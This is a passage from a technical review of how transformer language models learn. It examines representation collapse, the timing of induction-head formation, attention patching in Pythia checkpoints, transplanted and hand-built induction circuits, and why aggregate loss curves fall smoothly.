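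where d is the frequency direction, λ measures how strongly the prediction relies on it, and c carries what the model takes from the context. A researcher could compute c at each early checkpoint and see whether these vectors are still nearly parallel. If token frequencies cause the collapse, most of the similarity should disappear with λd. If near-uniform attention causes it, c should stay similar within a text, because neighbouring positions average almost the same tokens, but it should differ between texts.

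A stronger test would change training. In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) added a constant to each token's output score and initialized it to the logarithm of that token's frequency. The model then starts with the right frequencies and doesn't have to encode them in its hidden states. This improved translation models' early performance on five of six datasets. The researchers also found that these constants barely move from their starting values in ordinary training, so the network has to store frequencies elsewhere.

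Applied to language model pretraining, this change could be crossed with Gopalani and Hu's attention intervention. Some runs would start with the correct frequencies, some would receive a useful attention pattern such as attention to the previous token, some would get both and some neither. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change | If token frequencies cause the collapse | If slow attention learning causes it |
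|---|---|---|
| Correct frequencies from the start | Hidden states stay varied | Collapse remains |
| Useful attention pattern from the start | Collapse changes little | Collapse is weaker or shorter |

The runs would need to measure hidden states, because repetition would not distinguish between the explanations. A model that starts with the correct token frequencies will still repeat the most common token until it learns to use context. The runs would also need several seeds and a checkpoint at nearly every step for the first few hundred steps, because Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to time the collapse precisely.

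The same runs could also show whether the collapse is related to the induction bump. Starting with the correct frequencies saves a model up to a few hundred steps, so the bump should come about that much earlier even if the two are unrelated. If the collapse disappears and the bump shifts by no more than this, the collapse is not the start of a plateau that ends when induction heads form. A much larger shift would suggest that parallel hidden states delay the formation of induction heads, perhaps by weakening the gradient on the queries and keys in later layers.

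## Do synthetic plateau lengths predict when induction heads form in text?

Plateau lengths on synthetic tasks do not predict when induction heads form in text. On synthetic tasks, induction heads take far longer to form when the context is longer, but language models with longer contexts form them after fewer training steps. A short formula fitted to language models does predict the timing to within about a factor of two, but it isn't derived from any theory of how attention develops.

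### Timing on a recall task

The synthetic task closest to an induction head's job in text is associative recall. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model has to output that token's partner. After K R, M T, P D, M, for example, the answer is T. Zucchet and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on this task and counted the steps until accuracy reached 5%. With V possible tokens and P pairs per sequence, the plateau length was close to

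0.55 · V^0.79 · P^2.25

With 256 possible tokens, this gives about 4,700 steps for 8 pairs and 22,500 for 16. Zucchet and colleagues suspect the exponent on P is so high because the model has to learn two concentrated attention patterns together, and each adds to the exponent.

The exponent is close to the one Muşat and colleagues proved for their simplified two-layer model, where the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau about four times longer according to the proof, and 4.8 times longer according to the fitted formula. The two agree well even though the proof assumes plain gradient descent on a model with three trainable parameters, while Zucchet and colleagues trained full transformers with Adam.

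Repetition shortens the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues' models learned up to four times faster when the queried pair appeared several times in a sequence, and up to twice as fast when two of the tokens were queried more often across the dataset. Zucchet and colleagues measured both speedups on test sequences without repetition.

The theory explains the first effect. In single-location regression, B copies of the relevant vector make the plateau about B times shorter, because uniform attention then puts B times as much weight on that vector. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves a related result for induction heads, that in a context full of distractors, the gradient that builds the circuit is proportional to the number of relevant blocks. Too much repetition has a drawback, though. If the queried pair usually appears more than once, a model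 can do well by outputting the most frequent value, a shortcut that fails when every pair appears only once.

### A formula for text

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured when induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text. Most of their models were two-layer transformers with 50 million weights, each trained on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences in each training update, and the context length C, the number of tokens in each sequence. B ranged from 4 to 512 with C fixed at 1,024, and C ranged from 4 to 2,048 with B fixed at 16. They also trained 14 models with 125 or 350 million weights and analysed six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion.

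To find the emergence point, they computed the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint and fitted three connected straight lines to the resulting curve, for the flat start, the rise and the final level. The emergence point is the start of the rise, where the first two lines meet.

Models with context lengths of 4, 8 or 16 never formed induction heads. For the other 35 models, the fit was

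U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates at the emergence point. Each update processes B·C tokens, so the number of tokens is

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the numerator of the first formula is about 574,000 and the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5, or 205, so the heads should begin to form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The table compares the formula with results from the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues ran with three seeds each. It also includes the setting used for Pythia.

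| Batch size | Context length | Updates, formula | Tokens, formula | Updates, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 60 million | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million | 810 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 (Pythia) | 390 | 820 million | – |

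Under the formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%. The number of tokens needed to form induction heads therefore depends on these settings. Large models take a billion or more, but a model trained in small batches can form them with a twentieth as many.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads back to the training samples that influenced them most. These samples were spread evenly over training, even though the heads formed abruptly. Influential samples from earlier or later in training worked just as well when swapped into the period when the heads emerged, and the heads kept developing even with 95% of that period's samples masked. The paper concludes that the heads form once the model has seen a critical number of tokens. No special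 batch of data seems to trigger the change. However, Aoyama and colleagues' results show that the critical number depends heavily on how the tokens are divided into updates.

### How reliable the formula is

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of .986 between predicted and observed token counts. The correlation overstates how much the formula explains, because both counts include B·C, the known number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. Even if every model had formed induction heads after the same number of updates, the token counts would have differed enormously, and B·C alone would have predicted the differences.

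A better measure is how well the formula predicts the number of updates for models left out of the fit. Aoyama and colleagues fitted it five times, each time to 28 of the 35 models, and tested it on the other seven. It accounted for 77% to 93% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

The largest prediction error in the table is at a batch size of 16 and a context length of 2,048, where the heads formed about 58% later than predicted. The three runs differed by only a few per cent, so variation between seeds can't explain this.

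The prediction errors also follow a pattern. Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 cut the measured number of updates by a factor of 3.3, but going from 128 to 512 cut it by a factor of only 1.2. A single power law would give factors of 2.2 and 1.7. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that larger batches help by making the gradient less noisy, and that this benefit runs out once the gradient is accurate enough. The mathematical models of synthetic tasks assume unlimited data at every step, so batch size has no influence on their plateaus.

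*What Survives the Reset* offers an independent check because the formula was not fitted to its models. It trained 12-layer models with 127 million weights on a different collection of web text, in batches of 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The formula puts the start of the rise at about 2,350 updates, or 38.5 million tokens. The models without prior training formed their induction heads between roughly 21 and 42 million tokens, so the prediction is roughly right but probably somewhat late.

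One possible reason is that these models had a smaller vocabulary, with 16,000 tokens compared with about 50,000 in Aoyama and colleagues' main experiments. On the recall task, such a reduction would shorten the plateau by about 60%. But the architecture and learning rates differed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads formed (p = .966). The 95% confidence interval for a tenfold increase in model size runs from 26% fewer to 33% more updates. Above 350 million weights, however, the only evidence comes from Pythia, whose models all used the same batch size and context length.

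Larger models don't seem to learn the right attention pattern much sooner, either on text or on synthetic tasks. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with transformers on single-location regression, doubling the number of layers lengthened the plateau by about 4%, and doubling the number of heads lengthened it by about 12%.

### Why a longer context has opposite effects

On the recall task, a longer context delays induction heads whether training is measured in updates or tokens. In text, a longer context makes them form after fewer updates but more tokens. Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the tokens needed on the recall task by about 9.5, while doubling the context length in text multiplies them by 1.3.

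A context of 1,024 tokens has room for 512 pairs. With that many pairs and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the recall formula gives a plateau of 3.5 billion steps, more than a million times what Aoyama and colleagues measured. Zucchet and colleagues never proposed applying the formula directly to text, and these inputs are far outside the range of their experiments. Still, a defender of the synthetic account has to explain why text is so much easier.

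Aoyama and colleagues suggest that lengthening the context in text does three things at once:

1. The model sees more tokens per update.
2. Each sequence contains more repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens.
3. Finding the right earlier token becomes harder, because there are more distractors and the match can be further away.

They think the first two effects dominate in text, while the recall task isolates the third.

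How these models are trained supports the first part of this explanation. On the recall task, only the answer to the final query counts towards the loss, so extra pairs add distractors but no extra predictions. In text, the model predicts the next token at every position, so doubling the context length doubles the number of predictions that contribute to each update.

In the fit to all 35 models, the exponent for context length is larger than the one for batch size (0.62 against 0.37), and their confidence intervals narrowly miss overlapping. The exponents would be equal if only the number of tokens per update mattered, so a longer context seems to help by more than the extra tokens alone. The additional benefit may come from more repetition. In Aoyama and colleagues' web text, roughly 1% of tokens complete a repeated pair within a 64-token sequence, compared with about 6% within a 1,024-token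 sequence. The difference between the exponents is uncertain, though, because it is smaller (0.59 against 0.47) in the fits to the six settings with three seeds.

There are also signs of the third effect. At a batch size of 16, going from 64 to 256 tokens of context cut the measured number of updates by a factor of 3.0, and going from 256 to 1,024 cut it by a factor of 2.1. Doubling the context to 2,048 cut it by a factor of only 1.1. In another series, with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the heads may have formed later at the longest contexts. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the first two effects level off while retrieval keeps getting harder, but they stress that they don't know whether this is the cause or whether the reversal would appear in other settings. If they are right, the delay seen on synthetic tasks also occurs in text, but the first two effects outweigh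 it at ordinary context lengths.

Muşat and colleagues give another reason the delay might be weak in text. Related words tend to occur in clusters, so the earlier occurrence that an induction head needs is often close by. They suggest treating this clustering as shortening the effective context. On this view, extending the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens would make retrieval only slightly harder. In the recall task, by contrast, the matching pair can be anywhere in the sequence.

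Differences in how emergence was measured do not explain the contrast. Zucchet and colleagues timed the rise in accuracy, while the formula for text gives the time when attention starts to rise. But when Aoyama and colleagues timed accuracy at completing repeated random sequences, the exponents on batch size and context length grew to 0.59 and 0.80, so a longer context brought the rise in accuracy forward even more than the rise in attention.

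A direct test would vary the context length while keeping the number of tokens per update fixed. Batches of 64 sequences of 256 tokens and batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens both contain 16,384 tokens. The formula predicts that induction heads will form after about 4,000 updates with the shorter sequences and 2,800 with the longer ones. If harder retrieval outweighed the extra repetition, the models with the longer context would form them more slowly. A third set of runs, with some repeated pairs removed from the longer sequences, would help separate the two effects.

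### Why repetition changes the slope more than the start

Aoyama and colleagues also varied repetition in natural text while holding batch size and context length fixed. They selected passages to control what share contained at least one repeated pair of neighbouring tokens. When the share was only 30%, no induction heads formed. At higher shares, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply (a rank correlation of 0.93) and reach a higher level, but it didn't significantly change the point in training at which the rise began.

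This conflicts with the synthetic results, where repetition shortens the plateau itself. If only some passages contain the pattern that the circuit exploits, increasing their share should strengthen the average gradient towards the circuit from the start. The theory in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* also suggests that the circuit should emerge earlier.

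The evidence against a shift is weak, however. The rank correlation between repetition and the emergence point was −0.64, in the direction the synthetic results predict. The reported p-value of .12 corresponds to only seven runs, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in size to be significant. The checkpoints were also 10 million tokens apart around the time heads begin to form, which is at about 21 million tokens with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 64. A fourfold shift would probably have shown up, but one of 20 or 30% could easily have been missed.

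The two experiments also changed different things. Zucchet and colleagues increased how often the needed pair appeared within a sequence, which makes it easier for diffuse attention to pick up. Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of passages with any repeated pair, which gives the model more passages to learn from but doesn't necessarily make the pattern easier to find in any of them. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since a steeper rise reaches 5% accuracy sooner even if it starts at the same time.

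Aoyama and colleagues then used two quantities to study how much repetition is needed for induction heads to form at all. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of these repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine words are repeats (the second and third "the" and the second "cat"). Only the third "the" is followed by a word that also followed an earlier "the", namely "cat", so frequency and reliability are both one third.

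They trained 60 models on artificial sequences of 64 tokens that followed the word-pair statistics of web text but had set levels of frequency and reliability. Induction heads formed only above a fairly clear boundary, close to

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be about 0.37 if a tenth of the tokens are repeats, but only about 0.20 if half are. Reliability matters more than frequency. Heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, although the sequences contained just as many repeated pairs. This makes sense because at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies the token that came next last time is wrong nine times out of ten.

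Ordinary text falls below this boundary, where induction heads are not expected to form. In 1,024-token sequences of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, frequency averages 0.46 and reliability averages 0.14, below the boundary of 0.21 at that frequency. In 64-token sequences, reliability averages 0.07, below the boundary of 0.30. Induction heads still form in models trained on this text at both lengths.

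The likely reason is that averages hide the most useful cases. A rare surname may be followed by the same token nearly every time, while "the" almost never is. The artificial sequences applied the same repetition rates to every token, and Aoyama and colleagues say it is an open question whether this approximates language sensibly. The boundary is therefore good evidence that reliability matters, but it can't be used as a threshold for real training data.

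A further experiment suggests that other features of language also help induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues built fully artificial data with different distributions of token frequency, with or without groups of tokens that behave alike. When repetition was plentiful and each token influenced the next, heads formed under every distribution. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, near the boundary, they formed only if the data had both groups of similar tokens and the very uneven token frequencies typical of language. Synthetic tasks with equally common, interchangeable tokens lack both features, which may be one reason induction heads look so hard to learn in those tasks.

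### An extrapolation to OLMo-2 7B

The formula can also give a rough date for induction heads in OLMo-2 7B, one of the models in which Gopalani and Hu found representation collapse. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, report that it trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The formula gives

U = 574,000 / (13.0 × 173.6) ≈ 254 updates

or about 1.07 billion tokens. This is an extrapolation, because the context is twice as long as any in the fit.

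In Gopalani and Hu's measurements, most of the collapse disappeared between steps 150 and 600, the two earliest public checkpoints. Induction heads are predicted to start forming between those steps, so the collapse may disappear at about the same time.

But the two checkpoints are 1.9 billion tokens apart, so many other estimates would also fall between them. For example, if contexts longer than 2,048 tokens brought no further benefit, the formula would give 390 updates, the same as for Pythia.

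There is also reason to think that 254 is too early. Walsh and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, so at step 254 it was 13% of its peak. The updates up to that point were equivalent to about 16 at the full rate. Aoyama and colleagues' own models warmed up over 1% of training. With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, that is about 600 updates, and the heads formed well after warmup ended. Walsh and colleagues also removed documents with long runs of repeated text, which could make the rise less steep.

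Even an exact match in timing would not show that induction heads end the collapse, because learning bigrams could end it too.

Computing prefix-matching scores at the two checkpoints would be a quick first test. The formula predicts scores near chance at step 150 and clearly higher scores at step 600. If the scores are still near chance at step 600, most of the collapse went away without induction heads.

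## What happens when a language model is given the missing attention patterns?

Replacing a few of a Pythia model's attention patterns with those of a slightly later checkpoint can make it correctly answer a prompt it would otherwise get wrong. Building a working induction circuit into a new model before training puts it well ahead of an ordinary model early on. These are the most direct tests yet of whether language models can't improve until they learn the right attention patterns, as happens with small transformers on synthetic tasks. Both results are consistent with that explanation. But the Pythia experiments changed finished checkpoints rather than the training itself, and an induction circuit includes more than attention patterns.

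### When Pythia models learn a task

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, analysed 50 Pythia training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. They tested four skills, using one prompt for each:

- **Copying:** a string of numbers appears twice, and the model has to supply the last number of the second copy.
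- **In-context repetition:** "atten" and "tion" have appeared together earlier, and the model has to complete a new "atten".
- **Pattern completion:** the model has to continue a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** a text like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary".

A model passes if it gives the correct token the highest probability. If the final checkpoint passed, Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find the first one that did, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the part of the run that had to contain the change. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. It works only if a model keeps the skill once it has learned it, which they checked. They put the emergence point midway between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

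All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to copy, but some smaller models never did. The point in training at which copying emerged varied widely between seeds. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the same experiments, describes one 410-million-weight model in which the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then jumped to about 0.6. Because the probability itself jumped, the abrupt change is not just an effect of counting only the top answer.

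It is harder to tell how sudden the change was. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens, apart, so a change that took a billion tokens would look instantaneous. The gap between checkpoints is nearly as long as the whole induction bump in Olsson and colleagues' full-scale models.

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds to the initial weights. But van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 of the 50 runs for *PolyPythias*, and they varied the order and grouping of the training text along with the initial weights, so either could be responsible.

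Testing a single prompt may also make training look more erratic than it is. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads, which are part of the induction circuit, emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed of the smallest Pythia model.

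### Patching patterns into an earlier checkpoint

To find out what had changed when a skill emerged, Baherwani and colleagues used attention patching:

1. They ran the first successful checkpoint on the prompt and saved the attention pattern of every head.
2. They ran the previous checkpoint on the same prompt, but replaced one head's pattern S with the saved pattern S′. The head's output changed from SV to S′V, where V contains the earlier checkpoint's own value vectors, the transformed hidden states that the head averages.
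3. They recorded how much the probability of the correct token rose, and repeated this for every head.
4. They discarded attention sinks, which are heads that direct their attention to the first token whatever the text. In practice, they dropped any head whose weight on the first token had risen at every position.
5. They ranked the remaining heads by their effect and patched up to 16 of the best at once.

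Patching 16 heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching fewer recovered less. On the copying prompt, patching just two heads produced most of the gain. One had learned to attend to the previous token and the other to the number that should come next. At the earlier checkpoint, both attended roughly uniformly, as the account based on synthetic tasks predicts.

In indirect object identification, by contrast, one of the selected heads already put significant weight on "John" before the skill emerged, then shifted most of it to "Mary". Its attention was not near-uniform to begin with, so training had to correct a wrong pattern.

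The patch changes where heads attend but keeps the earlier checkpoint's value vectors and output weights. That checkpoint must therefore already have been able to turn a retrieved "Mary" into a prediction of "Mary". This agrees with the mathematical models, in which the output weights are learned before the attention patterns.

The saved pattern also reflects everything that the later checkpoint computed before that head, including in its MLPs. Once a head puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", the model has little of the task left to do. A matching head with a patched pattern no longer has to find the match, so it no longer depends on a previous-token head. If patching only a previous-token head helps, the benefit must come through other heads that can still use its output.

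### Was attention the bottleneck?

According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching activations from a working run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient for a behaviour, while patching from a failing run into a working one tests whether the behaviour needs the activations that were replaced. Baherwani and colleagues report only tests of sufficiency. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a successful patch doesn't rule out other components that would work equally well. The reverse test would put the earlier patterns into the later checkpoint and check whether it loses the skill.

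Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads for their effect on one prompt and then measured the combined effect on the same prompt, so some improvement was almost certain. They report no comparison with 16 random heads.

In seven models with 410 million weights, the top 16 heads for one copying prompt and the top 16 for another had between 2 and 10 heads in common, about 6 on average. Chance would give one or two. The selected heads are therefore not arbitrary, but most of them differ from prompt to prompt.

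On the neighbouring sums task, Gopalani and Hu showed that a ready-made attention pattern removed the plateau but a ready-made MLP did not. The Pythia experiments would be more informative if they included a similar comparison. If patching in the later checkpoint's MLP outputs worked as well as patching in its attention, attention would be only one of several things that improved together.

Even with these controls, the patch would show what the model lacked just before it succeeded, which may not be what caused most of the delay. Suppose the hidden states that a head needs take 50 billion tokens to develop, and the head then learns its pattern within one billion. Patching the pattern into the last failing checkpoint would make the model succeed, even though learning the pattern caused almost none of the delay.

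Trying the same patch on much older checkpoints would help distinguish these cases. If it worked on a checkpoint from 50 billion tokens before the skill emerged, the rest of the network could already use the attention patterns long before they formed. If it worked only on the last checkpoint or two before the skill emerged, something other than the missing patterns had caused most of the delay.

### Changing attention during training

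Baherwani and colleagues intervened during training on synthetic tasks. In one task, each sequence shows a row of S coloured cells changing over time. A lookup table determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are four colours and 256 possible tables, so the model has to infer from earlier rows which table applies. The ideal attention pattern is simple because each new cell depends on only three cells in the previous row.

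The plateau length is the number of steps until the loss fell below 1.3 nats, just under the 1.39 nats a model gets by guessing evenly among four colours. Longer rows made the plateau longer, even though the number of tokens per update stayed the same. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps.

They then added a constant to the attention scores of the right positions before the softmax. The plateau shrank to about 100 steps, whatever the length of the rows. This extends Gopalani and Hu's result on the neighbouring sums to much longer sequences and a four-layer model.

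In another task, each output bit is the sum, modulo 2, of some of 16 bits, and the model has to discover which ones. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits and 12,870 ways to choose 8. With 8 relevant bits, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, whereas one with the attention bonus learned the task in under 1,000. The loss fell in jumps as the model learned one output bit at a time. In one jump that Baherwani and colleagues examined, the attention of two heads went from diffuse to concentrated at the same time.

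In both tasks, the right positions to attend to are fixed in advance, while an induction head has to find its target by matching tokens. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that attention patterns that depend on the tokens may behave differently. A bonus for attending to the right positions is also harder to apply to text, where the ideal pattern is unknown. Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys avoid that problem because they make induction easier to learn without specifying where to attend.

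### Do larger models learn sooner?

Larger Pythia models learned the skills earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so more heads give a better chance of finding it. Their synthetic experiments partly support this. On the task with 16 bits, a model with 128 very small heads learned quickly, and adding heads lowered the final loss. But heads that were too small slowed learning on the task with coloured cells, and more layers made the task with 16 bits harder to learn, so a larger model doesn't always have an advantage.

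The Pythia result is compatible with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that model size had no significant effect on when induction heads form, because the two studies timed different events. Aoyama and colleagues timed the first rise in prefix-matching scores, while Baherwani and colleagues timed the point at which one correct token overtakes every other token in the vocabulary. For that to happen, the model's circuit must be strong enough, and its other components must not push more strongly towards a different answer.

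The gap between these two events can be very long. Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the start of induction heads in Pythia at around step 390 of 143,000, yet the 410-million-weight model in the blog post failed the copying prompt for most of training. A lack of induction heads alone can't explain that failure.

The advantage of size also seems to stop growing. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested indirect object identification on 70 prompts, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. They measured only how strongly each model preferred the correct name to the other name. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as the one with 160 million. In models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the heads that copy the name emerged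 after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, and they did not clearly emerge earlier in larger models.

Baherwani and colleagues' largest model had 410 million weights, so their trend comes from the range where size appears to help most. They also note that their four skills are elementary.

### Transplanting an induction circuit

Reusing a trained model's weights can supply attention patterns for every text a model reads, whereas patching a single prompt supplies them only for that prompt. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen and colleagues trained a donor model with 127 million weights on 100 million words of English. They kept its transformer layers, replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output layer with new ones, and trained the resulting model on 30 million words of different English text. Any advantage over a new model had to come from the layers they kept.

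After the 30 million words, the median perplexity over three seeds was 88.4 for models that started from random weights and 70.9 for models that started from the donor. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the difference in loss is 0.22 nats per token.

Fittschen and colleagues used two opposite interventions to find the source of this gain. Grafting copies some of the donor's components into an otherwise random model. Re-drawing replaces those components in the donor with random weights. The circuit heads in the table are two previous-token heads and four induction heads. Layer 0 is the first layer.

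| Components | Gain recovered by grafting | Gain left after re-drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 and the six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Layer 0 alone | 14% | 30% |
| The six circuit heads alone | 15% | 59% |
| Six random heads alone | −12% | 97% |

The random heads are a good control because they came from the same layers of the donor as the circuit heads. Adding them to layer 0 raised the recovered gain by 23 percentage points, compared with 65 for the circuit heads. Trained heads of any kind helped a little in this setting, but most of the benefit was specific to the circuit.

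The 6% figure is due in large part to layer 0, since re-drawing that layer alone removes 70% of the gain. Fittschen and colleagues traced the layer's importance to its MLP, which adds nearly the same vector at every position. The previous-token heads use this nearly constant vector to attend by position regardless of the words. When the researchers set the MLP's output to zero, the strongest previous-token head's attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average instead, the head kept working.

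### Building the circuit by hand

The grafted weights might still contain some knowledge of English. To exclude this, Fittschen and colleagues wrote a circuit into a random model, using statistics from the donor to set the strength of each part but copying none of its weights. It has four parts:

1. Three heads in layer 0 attend to the current token and copy its identity into a reserved part of the residual stream.
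2. The MLP in layer 0 writes a constant vector at every position.
3. Two previous-token heads use the constant to attend one position back, and write to another reserved part.
4. Four induction heads do the usual matching and copying.

The previous-token heads rely on rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair p has its own speed θ(p). If the query and key are otherwise the same everywhere, the attention score depends only on the distance Δ between the two positions:

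score(Δ) = Σ A(p) cos(θ(p)Δ − φ(p))

where A(p) is the strength of pair p and φ(p) is an offset. For the fast-rotating pairs, Fittschen and colleagues set φ(p) equal to θ(p), so that each term is largest at Δ = 1, the previous token. The slow pairs barely rotate over short distances. Fittschen and colleagues used them to subtract a nearly constant amount, which brings the score to about zero at Δ = 2 and below zero at larger distances. The two heads then put 97% and 99% of their attention on the previous token.

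Before any training, the four induction heads had prefix-matching scores between 0.74 and 0.81. After training on 30 million words, the median perplexity was 70.5, slightly better than the donor's 70.9. The early advantage therefore doesn't require knowledge of English or previously trained weights.

This is strong evidence that a new model spends much of its early training without a circuit that would help it. It doesn't show that attention is the slow part to learn, because the hand-built circuit also includes the weights that copy tokens into the residual stream. Fittschen and colleagues could test whether attention is the slow part by building only the attention patterns and leaving the copying weights random, much as Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the circuit separately.

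### How long the advantage lasts

The benefit of starting from the full donor faded as ordinary models formed their own induction heads. In training runs of 100 million words, the perplexity advantage peaked at about 30%, when only the model that started from the donor had these heads. The advantage shrank as the baseline formed them, between about 15 and 30 million words, and was about 4% at the end. In runs of 300 million words, it was 0.8%, within the variation between seeds. A bottleneck that only delays learning should produce this kind of temporary advantage. Fittschen and colleagues did not follow the hand-built model beyond 30 million words.

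Another donor, trained on an artificial language of matching brackets called Shuffle-Dyck, had no induction circuit. It gave a smaller early advantage, but perplexity was still 3% lower than the baseline's after 300 million words. Something other than the induction circuit can therefore help for longer, though how it does so is unknown.

The size of the advantage may also depend on how the baseline is initialized. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% perplexity gain from training first on synthetic cellular automata. When they made the initial token embeddings much smaller, the model without this first stage improved more than the model with it, and the gap closed. Fittschen and colleagues tuned the learning rate to favour the randomly initialized baseline, but did not compare initialization schemes.

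Synthetic training can still make some skills emerge earlier. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that most of the benefit comes from the attention weights, and that the pretrained models have 22 times as many heads with above-chance prefix matching as random models. Baherwani and colleagues tried the method on models with 160 million weights, testing them every ten steps. In-context repetition emerged earlier than in models trained only on text, even counting the synthetic tokens. Training first on brackets had a similar effect. Neither method consistently sped up pattern completion, and the results are preliminary because they come from four seeds.

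### Does a ready-made circuit remove the bump?

Nobody knows yet whether the hand-built circuit removes the induction bump from the loss curve. Fittschen and colleagues report the model's perplexity at only one point, after 30 million words, or about 2,600 updates. A lower loss at that point could mean the bump had disappeared or had come earlier.

The full-donor results suggest that it comes earlier. After the reset, models that start from the donor have to get their induction heads working again with new embeddings. The heads recover in nearly the same positions as before, and the models' lead over the baseline grows as this happens.

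The hand-built heads attend to the right tokens from the start, but the output layer is random and must still learn to decode what they copy. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the loss fell smoothly when the network was given a working first layer and matching step and had only to learn copying. If the same holds for text, the loss on repeated tokens should fall smoothly from the first updates.

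Measuring that loss every few dozen updates would settle the question. The comparison should include a hand-built model with scrambled attention patterns but intact copying weights. If the model with correct patterns avoided the plateau and the scrambled one did not, attention would be the bottleneck for induction in text as well.

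## Why does total loss fall smoothly if single skills are learned abruptly?

A language model's total loss averages over so many skills that a sudden gain in one of them usually doesn't visibly change it. Averaging may not be the whole explanation, because training on many tasks at once can also make the plateau on each task much shorter. Most experiments on plateaus use a single task, so they can't show this effect.

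### Adding up sudden drops

A skill's effect on the total loss is the share of tokens it helps with multiplied by the average loss reduction on those tokens. A skill that reduces the loss by 3 nats on one token in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.0003 nats, even though it makes the right token about 20 times as probable wherever it applies. A skill that reduces the loss by 1 nat on a tenth of all tokens lowers the average by 0.1 nats. Copying repeated text is closer to the second kind of skill, which is why the induction bump is visible.

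A drop of 0.0003 nats would be too small to distinguish from the noise in a training curve. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over a batch of half a million tokens varies by about 0.004 nats from batch to batch, 14 times the size of the drop. A thousand skills that each lowered the loss by 0.0003 nats would together lower it by 0.3 nats. The curve would fall steadily if the model learned them at widely different times, but abruptly if it learned them all at once.

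*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured this smoothing on 64 parity tasks. In each task, the network must classify the sum of two particular bits in a random string as odd or even. The network generally learned the more common tasks first (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time). The loss on each task dropped sharply, but the weighted average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median task.

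A task with two parts can also have a plateau partway down its loss curve. In another experiment, the correct answer was 0 if two parities were both 1, and otherwise 1. One parity was specific to the task and the other was shared by several tasks. A network that has learned neither parity can reach a loss of 0.56 nats, because the answer is 1 three quarters of the time. Learning one parity lowers the achievable loss to 0.35 nats, because that parity determines the answer half the time and leaves 0 and 1 equally likely otherwise. Minniti and colleagues show a task whose loss paused near this level until the network learned the shared parity.

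### The quantization model

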